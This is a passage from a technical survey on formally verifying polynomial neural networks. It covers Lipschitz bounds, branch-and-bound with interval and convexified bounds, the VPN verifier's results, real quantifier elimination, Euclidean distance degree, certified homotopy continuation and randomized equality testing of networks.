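An early use of these certificates on neural networks was to bound the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. If we measure the size of an input change by the largest change in any coordinate, this constant is the maximum of t'∇f(x) over the inputs x and all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output f.

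In *Lipschitz constant estimation of neural networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) applied this to networks with ordinary activation functions whose slope lies between 0 and 1. They replaced the slope at each hidden unit with a free variable s in that range, which turns t'∇f into a polynomial in s and t. They then bounded its maximum with Handelman-type linear programs, which are smaller when the network is sparsely connected.

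A network with two hidden units shows how the method works. Let f(x) = φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(x₁ − x₂), where φ is the activation function. The polynomial to bound is s₁(t₁ + t₂) + s₂(t₁ − t₂), and its maximum is 2, because

2 − s₁(t₁ + t₂) − s₂(t₁ − t₂) = (s₁ + s₂)(1 − t₁) + (1 − s₁)(1 + t₂) + (1 − s₂)(1 − t₂).

Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, the simplest alternative, gives 4. Latorre and colleagues also obtained tighter bounds than earlier methods for this way of measuring changes, both on random networks and on networks trained on MNIST. Later in 2020, Chen, Lasserre, Magron and Pauwels used semidefinite programs based on a variant of Putinar's certificates to extend the approach to ReLU networks.

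Free slopes can make the bound too high, because in the real network one input determines all the slopes together. A polynomial network doesn't need them, since its gradient is already a polynomial in x. For the bilinear output 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂² on the box from −1 to 1, the quantity to maximise is

t₁(6x₁ + 5x₂) + t₂(5x₁ − 4x₂).

Its maximum is 12, reached when all four variables equal 1. If this output is a margin equal to 3 at some input, changing each coordinate by less than 1/4 cannot bring it to zero, as long as the changed input stays in the box. The constant 12 applies to every input in the box, so the verifier computes it only once. But it is determined by the steepest point in the box, so a separate certificate for the small region around one input can often prove a larger safe radius.

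## Verification by branch and bound

A bound that is too loose on a large box is often tight enough on each of its halves. Branch and bound uses this to turn a sound but incomplete method into a complete one. To prove that a margin m is positive on a box, the verifier keeps a list of unsettled boxes, which at first contains only the whole domain, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the box with the lowest lower bound from the list and halve its longest side.
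2. In each half, search for an input with m ≤ 0. If the search finds one, the claim is false.
3. Compute a lower bound on m over each half.
4. Discard a half if its bound is positive, and put it on the list otherwise.

If the list becomes empty, the claim is true, because the discarded and listed boxes together always cover the domain and m is positive on every discarded box. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a general-purpose solver of this type in *GEAR*. They note that the splitting rule and the search affect only speed, so a poor choice of either can't produce a false proof.

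The loop converges if the lower bound approaches the true minimum as a box shrinks, and if the verifier keeps selecting the box with the lowest bound. When the minimum is positive, all boxes eventually become small enough to discard. When it is negative, the boxes around the minimiser shrink until any point in them is a counterexample. If the minimum is exactly zero, the loop may run forever, so implementations stop at a tolerance. The pseudocode of Abad Rocamora and colleagues stops when the bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other and reports success if the smallest margin found is positive. That result can be wrong if the true minimum lies between −10⁻⁶ and 0.

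### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest lower bound. For x² − x on [0, 1], x² lies in [0, 1] and −x lies in [−1, 0], so the bound is −1. The true minimum is −0.25, at x = ½. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, which here combines x² = 0 with x = 1, although no single x satisfies both.

Splitting at ½ gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the left half and 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 on the right, so the overall bound rises to −0.75. With pieces of width w = ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the overall bound is −0.25 − w. In a network, every hidden unit may take the same pixels as input, so the same loss of tightness occurs many times.

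### Convexification

α-convexification keeps the terms together. On a box where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, it replaces a function g with

g_α(x) = g(x) + α Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ), with α ≥ 0.

Each product in the sum is at most zero inside the box, so g_α never exceeds g there. The new term also adds 2α to every eigenvalue of the Hessian of g, the matrix of second derivatives. If λ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of g's Hessian over the box, α = max(0, −λ/2) makes g_α convex there. Descent can then find the minimum of g_α, which is a lower bound on g. The function x² − x is already convex, so α is 0 and the bound is exactly −0.25.

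For xy on the box from −1 to 1, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 1 and −1, so α = ½ and g_α = ½(x + y)² − 1. The minimum of g_α is −1, which is again the exact minimum of the original polynomial. This is the earlier certificate for 1 + xy in another form, with α multiplying both box constraints.

The bound is too low by at most α Σ wᵢ²/4, where wᵢ is the width of the box in coordinate i. Halving every side divides this maximum error by four. The table shows the effect for the function x⁴ − x² on [−1, 1]. The function's Hessian, 12x² − 2, is at least −2, so α = 1, and its true minimum is −0.25.

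| Equal pieces | Interval bound | Convexified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.47 |
| 4 | −0.94 | −0.31 |
| 8 | −0.68 | −0.26 |

A good λ is hard to find when the Hessian varies with x. Interval arithmetic can bound the Hessian's entries, but here too it treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent. If it computes x² as x times x on [−1, 1], it gets the range [−1, 1], and the Hessian bound drops from −2 to −14. This raises α to 7 and lowers the bound on the undivided interval from −1 to −7.

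### Why the number of boxes explodes

Suppose each of n pixels may change by ε, and the true minimum of the margin is μ > 0. Convexification on the undivided box has an error of at most αnε². If this bound is less than μ, one box is enough. If the bound is just under 4μ, halving every side is guaranteed to be enough, but for 784 pixels this produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Doubling ε quadruples the bound, so it can move a problem from the first case to the second.

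The verifier can discard many boxes before it has halved every side, so the actual number of boxes may be far smaller. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time bounding method can keep the number of boxes polynomial for every network, because the problem on a box is NP-hard.

### VPN, a verifier for polynomial networks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues presented VPN in 2022 as the first verification algorithm for polynomial networks. It searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and computes lower bounds by α-convexification.

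To find α, VPN first computes an interval for every entry of the Hessian. Let C contain the midpoints of these intervals and R their half-widths. Subtracting each row sum of R from the matching diagonal entry of C gives a matrix L. The difference H − L is diagonally dominant for every possible Hessian H, so it has no negative eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of L is therefore a valid λ.

For a 96-by-96 colour image, L has about 764 million entries. VPN never stores L, because power iteration uses only products of L with a vector. VPN computes these products from the layer weights, in time proportional to the product of the degree, the number of inputs and the number of hidden units.

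Some of VPN's shortcuts loosen the bound. Power iteration finds ρ, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of L, and VPN sets α = ρ/2 even if that eigenvalue is positive. For x² − x this gives α = 1 and a bound of −0.5. A second power iteration, on L − ρI, would find the smallest eigenvalue. VPN also computes α only once, for the original box. That value remains valid on smaller boxes, but recomputing it could tighten the bound. For example, x⁴ − x² is convex on [½, 1], so recomputing α there would make the bound exact.

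VPN takes another shortcut that affects soundness, using the value that descent reaches on g_α as the lower bound. Descent approaches a minimum from above, so an unfinished run gives a bound that is slightly too high. A strict verifier could instead use the minimum of the tangent plane at the final point. The plane lies below the convex function, and its minimum over a box is easy to compute exactly.

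### VPN's results

The first comparison is between VPN and Gurobi, a commercial solver, on degree-two networks with 16 hidden units. VPN had 60 seconds for each pair of an image and a rival class, while Gurobi ran until it converged. The table counts correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images.

| Dataset and radius | VPN: refuted / verified / timed out | Gurobi: refuted / verified | Average time, VPN and Gurobi |
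|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 682 / 267 / 12 | 691 / 270 | 1.4 s and 6.3 s |
| MNIST, 0.06 | 790 / 155 / 16 | 799 / 162 | 1.5 s and 4.5 s |
| CIFAR10, 1/255 | 183 / 277 / 0 | 183 / 277 | 1.0 s and 250 s |
| CIFAR10, 4/255 | 427 / 28 / 5 | 429 / 31 | 0.9 s and 88 s |

CIFAR10 images are small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each. Gurobi was given the expanded quadratic, whose matrix grows with the square of the number of inputs, and ran out of memory on STL10's 96-by-96 images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues restricted this test to degree two because they considered Gurobi unable to handle higher degrees, but they also say it can solve problems with nonconvex quadratic constraints. A deeper network can be written in that form by making each hidden unit a variable with its own quadratic equation.

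The second comparison replaces VPN's lower bound with one from interval arithmetic or DeepT-Fast, with a time limit of 120 seconds. DeepT-Fast uses zonotopes, which are sets that express many quantities through shared variables. For example, a zonotope method represents x in [0, 1] as ½ + ½e, with e between −1 and 1. The linear terms in e then cancel in x² − x, which interval arithmetic can't achieve. The percentages are shares of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The last column instead counts every image for which VPN's search found no counterexample, so it is an upper limit on the true share.

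| Network and radius | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4, 0.015 | 0% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, degree 4, 0.026 | 0% | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR10, degree 2, 2/255 | 0% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR10, degree 4, 1/255 | 0% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR10, degree 4, 2/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% |

VPN is almost exact in most rows, but it is much slower. On MNIST at radius 0.026, it takes 69 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 for DeepT-Fast. In the last two rows, doubling the radius widens the gap between verified and possible from about one percentage point to 14.

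Raising the degree has a worse effect. On MNIST, a degree-five network with 81 hidden units reached 88.0%, with an upper limit of 91.1%. Two degree-eight networks reached 0.0% and 0.6%, with upper limits of 80.2% and 91.6%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that VPN does not scale to high degrees and attribute this to interval errors that accumulate from layer to layer. A network with bilinear layers reaches degree eight in only three layers.

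More inputs also make verification harder. For degree-four networks on STL10 at radius 1/255, VPN verified 4.8% out of a possible 10.6% at full resolution, and 17.9% out of 18.0% when the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each resolution had its own trained network, so the number of inputs may not explain the whole difference.

### Linear bounds and general nonlinearities

Later general-purpose verifiers can also handle multiplication. One of the strongest, α,β-CROWN, works back from the output to the input, replacing each nonlinear operation with a linear function below or above it. This gives a linear lower bound on the margin, and the signs of the bound's coefficients determine where on the box the bound is smallest.

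For a product ab with a ≥ l and b ≥ k, the inequality (a − l)(b − k) ≥ 0 gives the linear lower bound ka + lb − kl. The upper limits of a and b give another, and these are two of McCormick's planes. For x² on [0, 1] they are 0 and 2x − 1, and either one alone gives a lower bound of −1 for x² − x. A linear program that uses both gives −0.5. The tangent to x² at ½ is x − ¼, which gives −0.25, the true minimum, because the x terms cancel. The bound therefore depends heavily on which linear function the verifier uses.

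According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), α,β-CROWN used branch and bound only for ReLU networks until 2023. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, which extends the method to other nonlinearities. GenBaB splits the range of a hidden unit instead of the input box, and it looks up the split point in a precomputed table. In a bilinear layer, only the factors Wx and Vx enter the products. Once their ranges are short, every product is nearly linear, so the number of subproblems depends on the number of factors instead of the number of pixels. This could be a large advantage for a narrow network on large images.

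There is only modest published evidence that splitting helps verify networks that contain products. With a limit of 300 seconds, GenBaB verified 72 of 92 instances on one small vision transformer, compared with 70 when it split only the ReLU units and 3 without splitting. On three LSTMs, recurrent networks that contain products but no ReLU, splitting raised the number of verified instances from 82 to 84, from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14. All these models also contain functions that are not polynomials, so the results are little evidence of how GenBaB would perform on a polynomial network.

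α,β-CROWN can also split the input box, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. That helps with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of just 20 inputs already produces a million boxes.

### Global solvers

A global solver takes a formula and a box and runs the same branch-and-bound loop. Some solvers specialise in polynomials, such as RAPOSa, which *Learning in Spatial Branching* (2024) uses for its experiments. RAPOSa replaces monomials with new variables and adds linear constraints from products of the variables' bounds. Handelman's certificates use the same products, and a dense quartic in 784 pixels has far too many of them.

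Zhou and colleagues tested their solver, GEAR, on 505 general benchmark problems with a limit of 180 seconds. GEAR, which combines linear bounds with a graphics processor, solved 421 problems, while Gurobi solved 401, SCIP 364 and BARON 297. GEAR solved 293 of its 421 without any splitting. The rest took a median of 318 boxes, and five took at least 100,000. GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables, which is enough for MNIST images but not for CIFAR10 images. The benchmark problems are not neural networks, so these results are only a rough guide to how the solvers would perform on neural networks.

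Numerical tolerances can also make a solver's bounds wrong. *Solving the Heilbronn Triangle Problem using Global Optimization Methods* (2025) used BARON and Gurobi to place five points in a square so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The proven optimum is √3/9, or about 0.1924501, but BARON reported that it lies between 0.1924553 and 0.1924562. A solver's report that a margin is at least 10⁻⁶ therefore needs a separate check before it counts as a proof.

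### How to read a timeout

A timeout means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The comparison with Gurobi suggests that a timeout is not even weak evidence of robustness, although an attack has failed. VPN timed out on 33 images in the rows above. Gurobi settled all of them, and the claim was false for 20 and true for 13.

A run stopped early still proves a lower bound on the margin. If the lowest bound among the unsettled boxes is −0.02, the margin is at least −0.02 throughout the domain, so the rival class can lead by at most 0.02. The smallest margin found so far helps decide whether to continue. If it is 0.5, the claim may well be true and the bound loose, so a better bound or more time may help. If it is 0.001, a stronger attack is worth trying first.

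Timeouts count as failures in the verified share of a test set and as successes in the upper limit. For the degree-four CIFAR10 network at radius 2/255, the true share could be between 16.5% and 30.5%, so quoting only one of these numbers would be misleading.

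## Exact answers from real algebra

When the minimum of a margin is exactly zero, branch and bound may run forever, but real algebra can settle even these cases. Every claim built from polynomial equations, inequalities, "for all" and "there exists" is decidable over the real numbers, meaning an algorithm can determine in finite time whether it is true. The worst-case running time grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs.

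### Eliminating one variable by hand

In the 1940s, Tarski showed that every statement about real polynomials has an equivalent one without "for all" or "there exists". Finding it is called quantifier elimination. In *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*, England (2024) gives the example of the claim that x² + bx + 1 > 0 for every x. A bilinear layer with a constant input can compute this polynomial with b as a weight, and quantifier elimination finds the values of b for which the claim is true.

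Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which Collins introduced in the 1970s, cuts the plane of all pairs (b, x) into cells on which the polynomial has a constant sign:

1. The number of real roots in x can change only where the discriminant b² − 4 is zero, so at b = −2 and b = 2.
2. These two points divide the b-axis into five cells, namely the points themselves and three intervals. Take a sample from each, such as −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3.
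3. Above each sample, the roots divide the x-line. At b = −3 the roots are about 0.38 and 2.62, which gives five cells. At b = −2 the only root is 1, which gives three. At b = 0 there is no root and a single cell. The positive samples mirror the negative ones, so there are 17 cells in total.
4. Test the sign of the polynomial at one point in each cell. Only above b = 0 is it positive in every cell, so the claim holds exactly when −2 < b < 2.

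If the claim fixes b in advance or covers all values of b, the procedure ends with "true" or "false" instead of a condition.

*Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* (2014) describes CAD as more efficient than Tarski's own method, but its running time is still doubly exponential in the number of variables. With more variables, step 1 repeats until only one variable is left. The discriminant of a polynomial of degree d can have degree d(d − 1), so for a quartic the bound on the degree rises to 12, 132 and 17,292 after the first three eliminations. With ten variables, it reaches about 10²⁷¹ after the last elimination. According to England, decades of improvements have made many more problems feasible but have not changed this growth.

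One improvement to CAD suits verification well. The algorithm picks a point, tests the claim there, and uses CAD theory to extend the result to a cell around the point. It then repeats this with a point outside all the cells found so far. If it finds a counterexample, it can stop, and if the cells cover the space without one, the claim is true. Because the cells may overlap, the algorithm often needs fewer and larger ones than a full decomposition of the space would.

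### Critical points instead of eliminations

Another family of algorithms computes a finite list of points that must include a counterexample if one exists. The obvious candidates are the points where the gradient of p is zero. For a quartic in n variables, these points are the solutions of n cubic equations. By Bézout's theorem, such a system has at most 3ⁿ isolated complex solutions, or 59,049 for ten variables.

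When the domain is all of space, checking only these candidates can miss a violation because p may have no minimum. For example, p = x² + (xy − 1)² − ½ has only one critical point, the origin, where p = ½. But at (0.1, 10), p = −0.49.

Distances avoid this problem. Suppose p is positive at some point u but not everywhere. Then the surface p = 0 is not empty, and one of its points is nearest to u. If the surface is smooth at that point, the line from u to the point meets the surface at a right angle, which gives a system of polynomial equations for the nearest point. Complete algorithms need extra steps for surfaces that are not smooth and for systems with infinitely many solutions.

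*Optimal Curve Straightening is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2019) credits Renegar with the fastest known algorithm for deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions has a real solution. For s conditions of degree at most d in n variables, the algorithm takes time (sd)^(O(n)). This is singly exponential in n and far faster than CAD, but the constant hidden in the exponent can still make the algorithm impractical.

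### The existential theory of the reals

The existential theory of the reals is the set of true statements that begin "there exist real numbers x₁, ..., xₙ such that" and continue with polynomial equations and inequalities. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether a statement of this form is true. It includes all of NP, and Canny showed that it lies within PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows whether ∃ℝ equals NP or PSPACE.

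A claim p > 0 is false exactly when some real x satisfies p(x) ≤ 0, so deciding whether it is false is a problem in the class ∃ℝ. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists a related problem as ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class: deciding whether quadratic equations q₁ = 0, ..., qₖ = 0 have a common real solution. They have one exactly when the quartic q₁² + ... + qₖ² reaches zero. A two-layer bilinear network can compute this quartic, with the qᵢ in its first layer and the sum of their squares in its second. Its output is a sum of squares and so is never negative, but deciding whether it is ever zero is ∃ℝ-complete, even when the inputs are restricted to a ball or to the box from −1 to 1. Deciding whether a single polynomial of degree at most three has a real zero takes only polynomial time.

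If the variables could only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution would be NP-complete, as *Dynamic Toolbox for ETRINV* (2019) notes, because a solution would be short enough to write down and check. Real solutions may have no such description. The chain of squares that forced huge numbers into certificates can also make the minimum of a positive output extremely small:

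(2x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − x₁²)² + ... + (xₘ − xₘ₋₁²)² + xₘ².

The first m terms are all zero only if x₁ = ½ and each later variable is the square of the one before, in which case the last term is 2^(−2ᵐ). The polynomial is therefore always positive, but with ten variables its minimum is below 10⁻³⁰⁸. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't reliably distinguish such a number from zero.

Some design questions combine "there exists" and "for all", such as whether there is a bias for which the output stays positive on every input. *On the Complexity of Identification in Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) cites Renegar's result that such questions can still be decided in PSPACE if the number of switches between the two quantifiers is constant.

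### The nearest point of the decision boundary

Alexandr and colleagues apply the distance method to robustness. Given a test input ξ, they look for the nearest input at which the predicted class c ties with another class for the highest score.

For a rival r, let B = f_r − f_c. The search for a tie should only consider points where no third class scores higher than c and r. Enforcing this would add one inequality for each other class, but the paper proves that the verifier can drop these inequalities. Suppose that x is the point nearest to ξ where c ties with any of its rivals, and that some third class scores higher than c at x. Since c scores higher than that class at ξ, the two must tie somewhere on the segment between ξ and x. That tie is closer to ξ than x is, which contradicts the choice of x.

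What remains is a system of n + 1 equations in x and one multiplier λ:

x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0 and B(x) = 0.

The first equation requires x − ξ to be perpendicular to the boundary. For example, the boundary of the earlier margin x₁² − x₂² consists of the lines x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁. At the input (2, 1), the solutions are the perpendicular projections of the input onto these lines, (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first is nearer, at the distance 1/√2 certified with the S-lemma.

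The method is specific to the Euclidean distance. The minimum of the margin over an n-dimensional box can lie in the interior or on a face of any dimension, which gives 3ⁿ possible locations, each with its own system of equations.

### Counting the critical points

The Euclidean distance degree (ED degree) of a boundary is the number of complex solutions x at smooth points of the boundary. Non-real solutions don't correspond to actual inputs, but counting them makes the total the same for almost every test input. Alexandr and colleagues use the ED degree to measure how hard a network is to verify exactly.

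For one hidden layer of h units that raise their input to the power d, and for almost all weights, the ED degree is

d[1 + (d − 1) + ... + (d − 1)^(m−1)], where m is the smaller of n and h.

With squaring units this is 2m, so 784 inputs and at least 784 hidden units give 1,568 critical points. The count is small because x can be eliminated by linear algebra. If the boundary is x'Ax + b'x + c = 0, then in coordinates along the eigenvectors of A,

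xᵢ = (ξᵢ − λbᵢ)/(1 + 2λσᵢ),

where σᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue. Substituting these expressions into the boundary equation leaves one equation in λ, of degree at most 2n. This is the trust-region problem in another form.

For s hidden layers, each at least as wide as the input, the degree of the polynomial is D = dˢ and the ED degree is

D[1 + (D − 1) + ... + (D − 1)^(n−1)].

Two layers of squaring units have D = 4, which gives 2(3ⁿ − 1) critical points. That is 52 for three inputs, 13,120 for eight and about 2 × 10³⁷⁴ for 784. With 784 inputs, adding a second wide layer therefore raises the number of critical points from 1,568 to more than anyone could list.

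Narrow layers reduce the count. The table compares the numerical results of Alexandr and colleagues with the formula for wide networks of the same degree.

| Inputs | Hidden widths | Power | Degree | ED degree found | Wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 2 | 4 | 128 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 4 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 8 | 328 | 456 |
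| 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 657 |

In the last row, the first layer has only two units, so the boundary depends on two linear combinations of the inputs, and a general plane curve of degree nine has 9² = 81 critical points. By the same reasoning, a two-layer network of squaring units that depends on ten linear combinations of 784 pixels has at most 118,096 critical points. A narrow first layer thus limits the exponent in the count. If the later layers have width one and the first is at least as wide as the input, the ED degree is D[1 + (d − 1) + ... + (d − 1)^(n−1)], which is 12 for the degree and number of inputs in the first row.

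Alexandr and colleagues also studied attention without softmax. Their module maps a matrix X of t tokens with d entries each to VX(X'AX), and a linear readout then separates two classes. The decision boundary is cubic in the N = td entries of X. A general cubic in N variables has ED degree 3(2ᴺ − 1), which is 3,069 for N = 10. The largest value they found for attention with N = 10 was 1,155, for two tokens of dimension five, while five tokens of dimension two gave at most 117. Attention is therefore much easier than a general cubic of the same size, though its ED degree still grows quickly with the token dimension.

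Training could in principle favor boundaries with fewer critical points. In two variables, a general ellipse or hyperbola has ED degree 4, a parabola has 3, and a circle or a pair of crossing lines has 2. Alexandr and colleagues trained a small network on XOR data with a penalty that pushes the boundary toward crossing lines, and report that the ED degree dropped from 4 to 2. But a penalty usually leaves a small error, and a hyperbola close to two crossing lines still has ED degree 4.

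### How many of them are real

Only the real solutions can be the nearest input, and their number depends on the test input. For one hyperbola that Alexandr and colleagues analyse, two of the four solutions are real when the test input is (0, 0), and all four are when it is (10, 0). The number of real solutions changes at test inputs where two solutions merge, and these inputs form a curve called the ED discriminant.

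The Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of real solutions of a random system. At each point, it multiplies the probability density of the system equalling zero by the average size of the Jacobian determinant, then integrates the product over all points. For random networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, whose outputs are Gaussian, the expected number with one input is d/√(2d − 1), or about 1.5 at degree four and 2.1 at degree eight. With n inputs, it grows at most like d^(n/2), whereas the complex count grows like dⁿ.

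The square root gives a rough idea of how many of the complex solutions are real. But the bound holds for fixed n as d grows, and its constant may depend heavily on n, so it is of little use for a quadratic or quartic in hundreds of variables. It also covers only random networks with one hidden layer. A solver can't identify the real solutions in advance, so it still has to compute all the complex ones.

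### Homotopy continuation

Homotopy continuation finds these solutions by deforming a system with known solutions into the one to be solved:

1. Choose a start system G with known solutions. For a cubic equation in one variable, x³ − 1 = 0 works.
2. Let F be the target system and define H(z, t) = γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z), where γ is a random complex number. At t = 0 the solutions of H = 0 are those of G, and at t = 1 they are those of F.
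3. From each known solution, take a short step along the tangent of its path as t increases. This is the prediction.
4. Correct the prediction with Newton's method at the new t. If the method doesn't converge, try a smaller step.
5. Repeat until t = 1. Discard the paths that go to infinity, keep the endpoints whose imaginary parts are below a tolerance, and take the one closest to ξ.

The random γ keeps paths from colliding. Deforming x² − 1 directly into x² + 1 gives x² = 1 − 2t, so the two paths meet at zero when t = ½. With γ = i, the equation at t = ½ is x² = i, and they stay apart throughout.

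Alexandr and colleagues run this procedure once for each rival class, using the software *HomotopyContinuation.jl* (Breiding and Timme, 2017). For a two-layer quartic with eight inputs, a start system based only on the degrees of the equations has 4⁹ = 262,144 solutions, each of which starts a path, but at most 13,120 paths can lead to critical points. For the attention modules, Alexandr and colleagues found that surplus paths caused numerical instability and the loss of valid solutions.

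They therefore used monodromy for these modules. The method starts from one solution, which is easy to construct by choosing x and λ first and then a bias and a test input that satisfy the equations. Moving the weights and the input around closed loops carries this solution to others. The search stops when further loops find nothing new, which is a heuristic, so the attention counts could in principle be too low.

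Once a solver has found all the critical points for one test input, it can follow them to another by changing only ξ. Alexandr and colleagues did this for 15,000 inputs to an attention module with 17 critical points, to map how many solutions are real.

### What "exact" requires

Alexandr and colleagues call their certification exact and promise provably correct certificates whenever the underlying algebraic problem can be solved. But their solver works in floating point and can miss solutions. A certificate means that no boundary point lies within the radius, so if the solver misses the nearest one, the certificate may be false. The solver can miss a solution when a path jumps to a neighbouring path during a step, or when a real solution has a computed imaginary part just above the tolerance.

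Interval arithmetic can prove that an approximate solution is close to a true one. Duff and Lee (2024), in *Certified homotopy tracking using the Krawczyk method*, describe such a test. For one equation F(x) = 0, an interval I with midpoint x, and a number Y close to 1/F′(x), compute

K = x − Y·F(x) + (1 − Y·F′(I))(I − x).

If K lies inside I, then I contains a solution. If 1 − Y·F′(I) also stays strictly between −1 and 1, the solution is unique in I. For F = x² − 2 and I = [1.3, 1.5], taking Y = 1/2.8 gives K ≈ [1.407, 1.421], which proves that I contains exactly one square root of 2. For several equations, F′ becomes a matrix and I a box.

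Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, added a function to HomotopyContinuation.jl that certifies endpoints with interval arithmetic. The same function can also replace the tolerance used to decide which solutions are real. Because the equations have real coefficients, the complex conjugate of a solution is also a solution. If a box is symmetric under conjugation and contains exactly one solution, that solution must therefore be real.

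Two paths may end at the same solution while another solution is missed, so certifying the endpoints alone does not prove that the list is complete. Duff and Lee therefore certify the whole path. They let t vary over a short interval and apply the same test to every system in that interval at once. In the example, I contains exactly one solution of x² = c for every c from 2 to 2.1, since K is then about [1.407, 1.457]. If the test succeeds, the tracker tries a larger step, and if it fails, a smaller one. A chain of boxes that pass the test from t = 0 to t = 1 proves that different starting solutions lead to different endpoints.

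Duff and Lee's theoretical analysis assumes exact arithmetic. *Belyi map verification using certified path tracking* (2026) reports that Guillemot and Lairez proved that another certified tracker, Algpath, is correct and always terminates in a more practical model of computation. Algpath first shrinks a box until a strict version of the test holds, then advances t as far as it can while a weaker version still holds. In *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking*, Lee (2025) bounds the number of steps in terms of a weighted length of the path.

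These trackers require that each path stay finite and that solutions never merge, including at t = 1. They also need a start system whose solutions are all known. Sometimes a count can prove that no solutions are missing. The formula for wide networks gives an upper bound on the number of isolated critical points for any boundary of degree D, so a solver that finds that many in disjoint certified boxes has found them all. For narrow networks and attention, the true number is smaller and mostly known only from numerical experiments, so this check is not available.

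Even a complete list of critical points can omit the nearest boundary point, because the equations only find points where the boundary is smooth. Consider B = x₂² − x₁³ and the input (−1, 0). The nearest boundary point is a cusp at the origin, at distance 1. The gradient of B is zero there, and the critical equations have no real solution. The pseudocode of Alexandr and colleagues would therefore leave the distance at infinity and certify every radius. Such boundaries are exceptional for wide networks with biases, but a strict verifier has to rule them out by showing that B and ∇B are never both zero at a point within the radius.

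### Sizes within reach

Alexandr and colleagues tested their verifier on networks with eight inputs, one hidden layer of 6 or 10 units and two classes. They planted points just inside the radius around some test inputs and trained the networks to misclassify those points, so a sound verifier must reject the claim of robustness at those inputs. The verifier rejected all 80 of them, along with 20% to 60% of the other inputs in each setting. This is good evidence that the solver rarely misses the nearest point on networks of this size, but it does not prove that any particular certificate is correct.

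Verification took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per input with squaring units and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubing units. By the formula above, the cubic networks have 189 critical points with 6 hidden units and 765 with 10, but the networks with 6 took slightly longer. The ED degree did not determine the running time in these tests, perhaps because the solver's start system did not exploit the narrow layer.

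The largest attention module had ten variables, and the deep networks in the table had at most five inputs. Symbolic elimination, which would avoid floating point, was infeasible for computing the ED discriminants of the attention modules. A two-layer classifier on full images would therefore need a very narrow first layer for these methods to handle it.

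## Checking whether two polynomial networks compute the same function

A closed form helps most when checking whether two networks have the same output on every input. Deciding whether a quartic is ever negative is NP-hard, but one random point is enough to check whether two networks are equal, with a negligible chance of error. This check is useful whenever someone rewrites a network, for instance by folding scales into the weights or reordering hidden units, and needs to confirm that the function hasn't changed.

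### The Schwartz–Zippel lemma

Suppose that q = f − g is a nonzero polynomial of degree D. Let S be a finite set of numbers, and draw each coordinate of x independently and uniformly from S. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma states that q(x) = 0 with probability at most D/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S.

The proof is by induction on the number of variables. A polynomial of degree D in one variable has at most D roots, so the lemma holds there. With more variables, group the terms of q by powers of x₁:

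q = q₀ + q₁x₁ + ... + qₖx₁ᵏ,

where each qᵢ is a polynomial in the other variables and qₖ is not the zero polynomial. The degree of qₖ is at most D − k. Draw x₂, ..., xₙ first. By the induction hypothesis, qₖ is zero at these values with probability at most (D − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, q has become a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone, and a random x₁ is one of its roots with probability at most k/|S|. The two probabilities add up to D/|S|.

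The proof uses only one fact about numbers, that a polynomial of degree k in one variable has at most k roots. This also holds modulo a prime, where a computer can calculate without rounding.

### Running the test

1. Read every weight as an exact fraction. A floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, so 0.1 in 32-bit format is really 13,421,773/2²⁷.
2. Choose a large prime p and replace each fraction with its value modulo p. Dividing by 2²⁷ means multiplying by the number whose product with 2²⁷ leaves remainder 1. For p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that number is 2³⁴.
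3. Draw every input coordinate at random from 0 to p − 1. A constant input for biases stays at 1.
4. Run both networks with all additions and multiplications modulo p, and compare the outputs.

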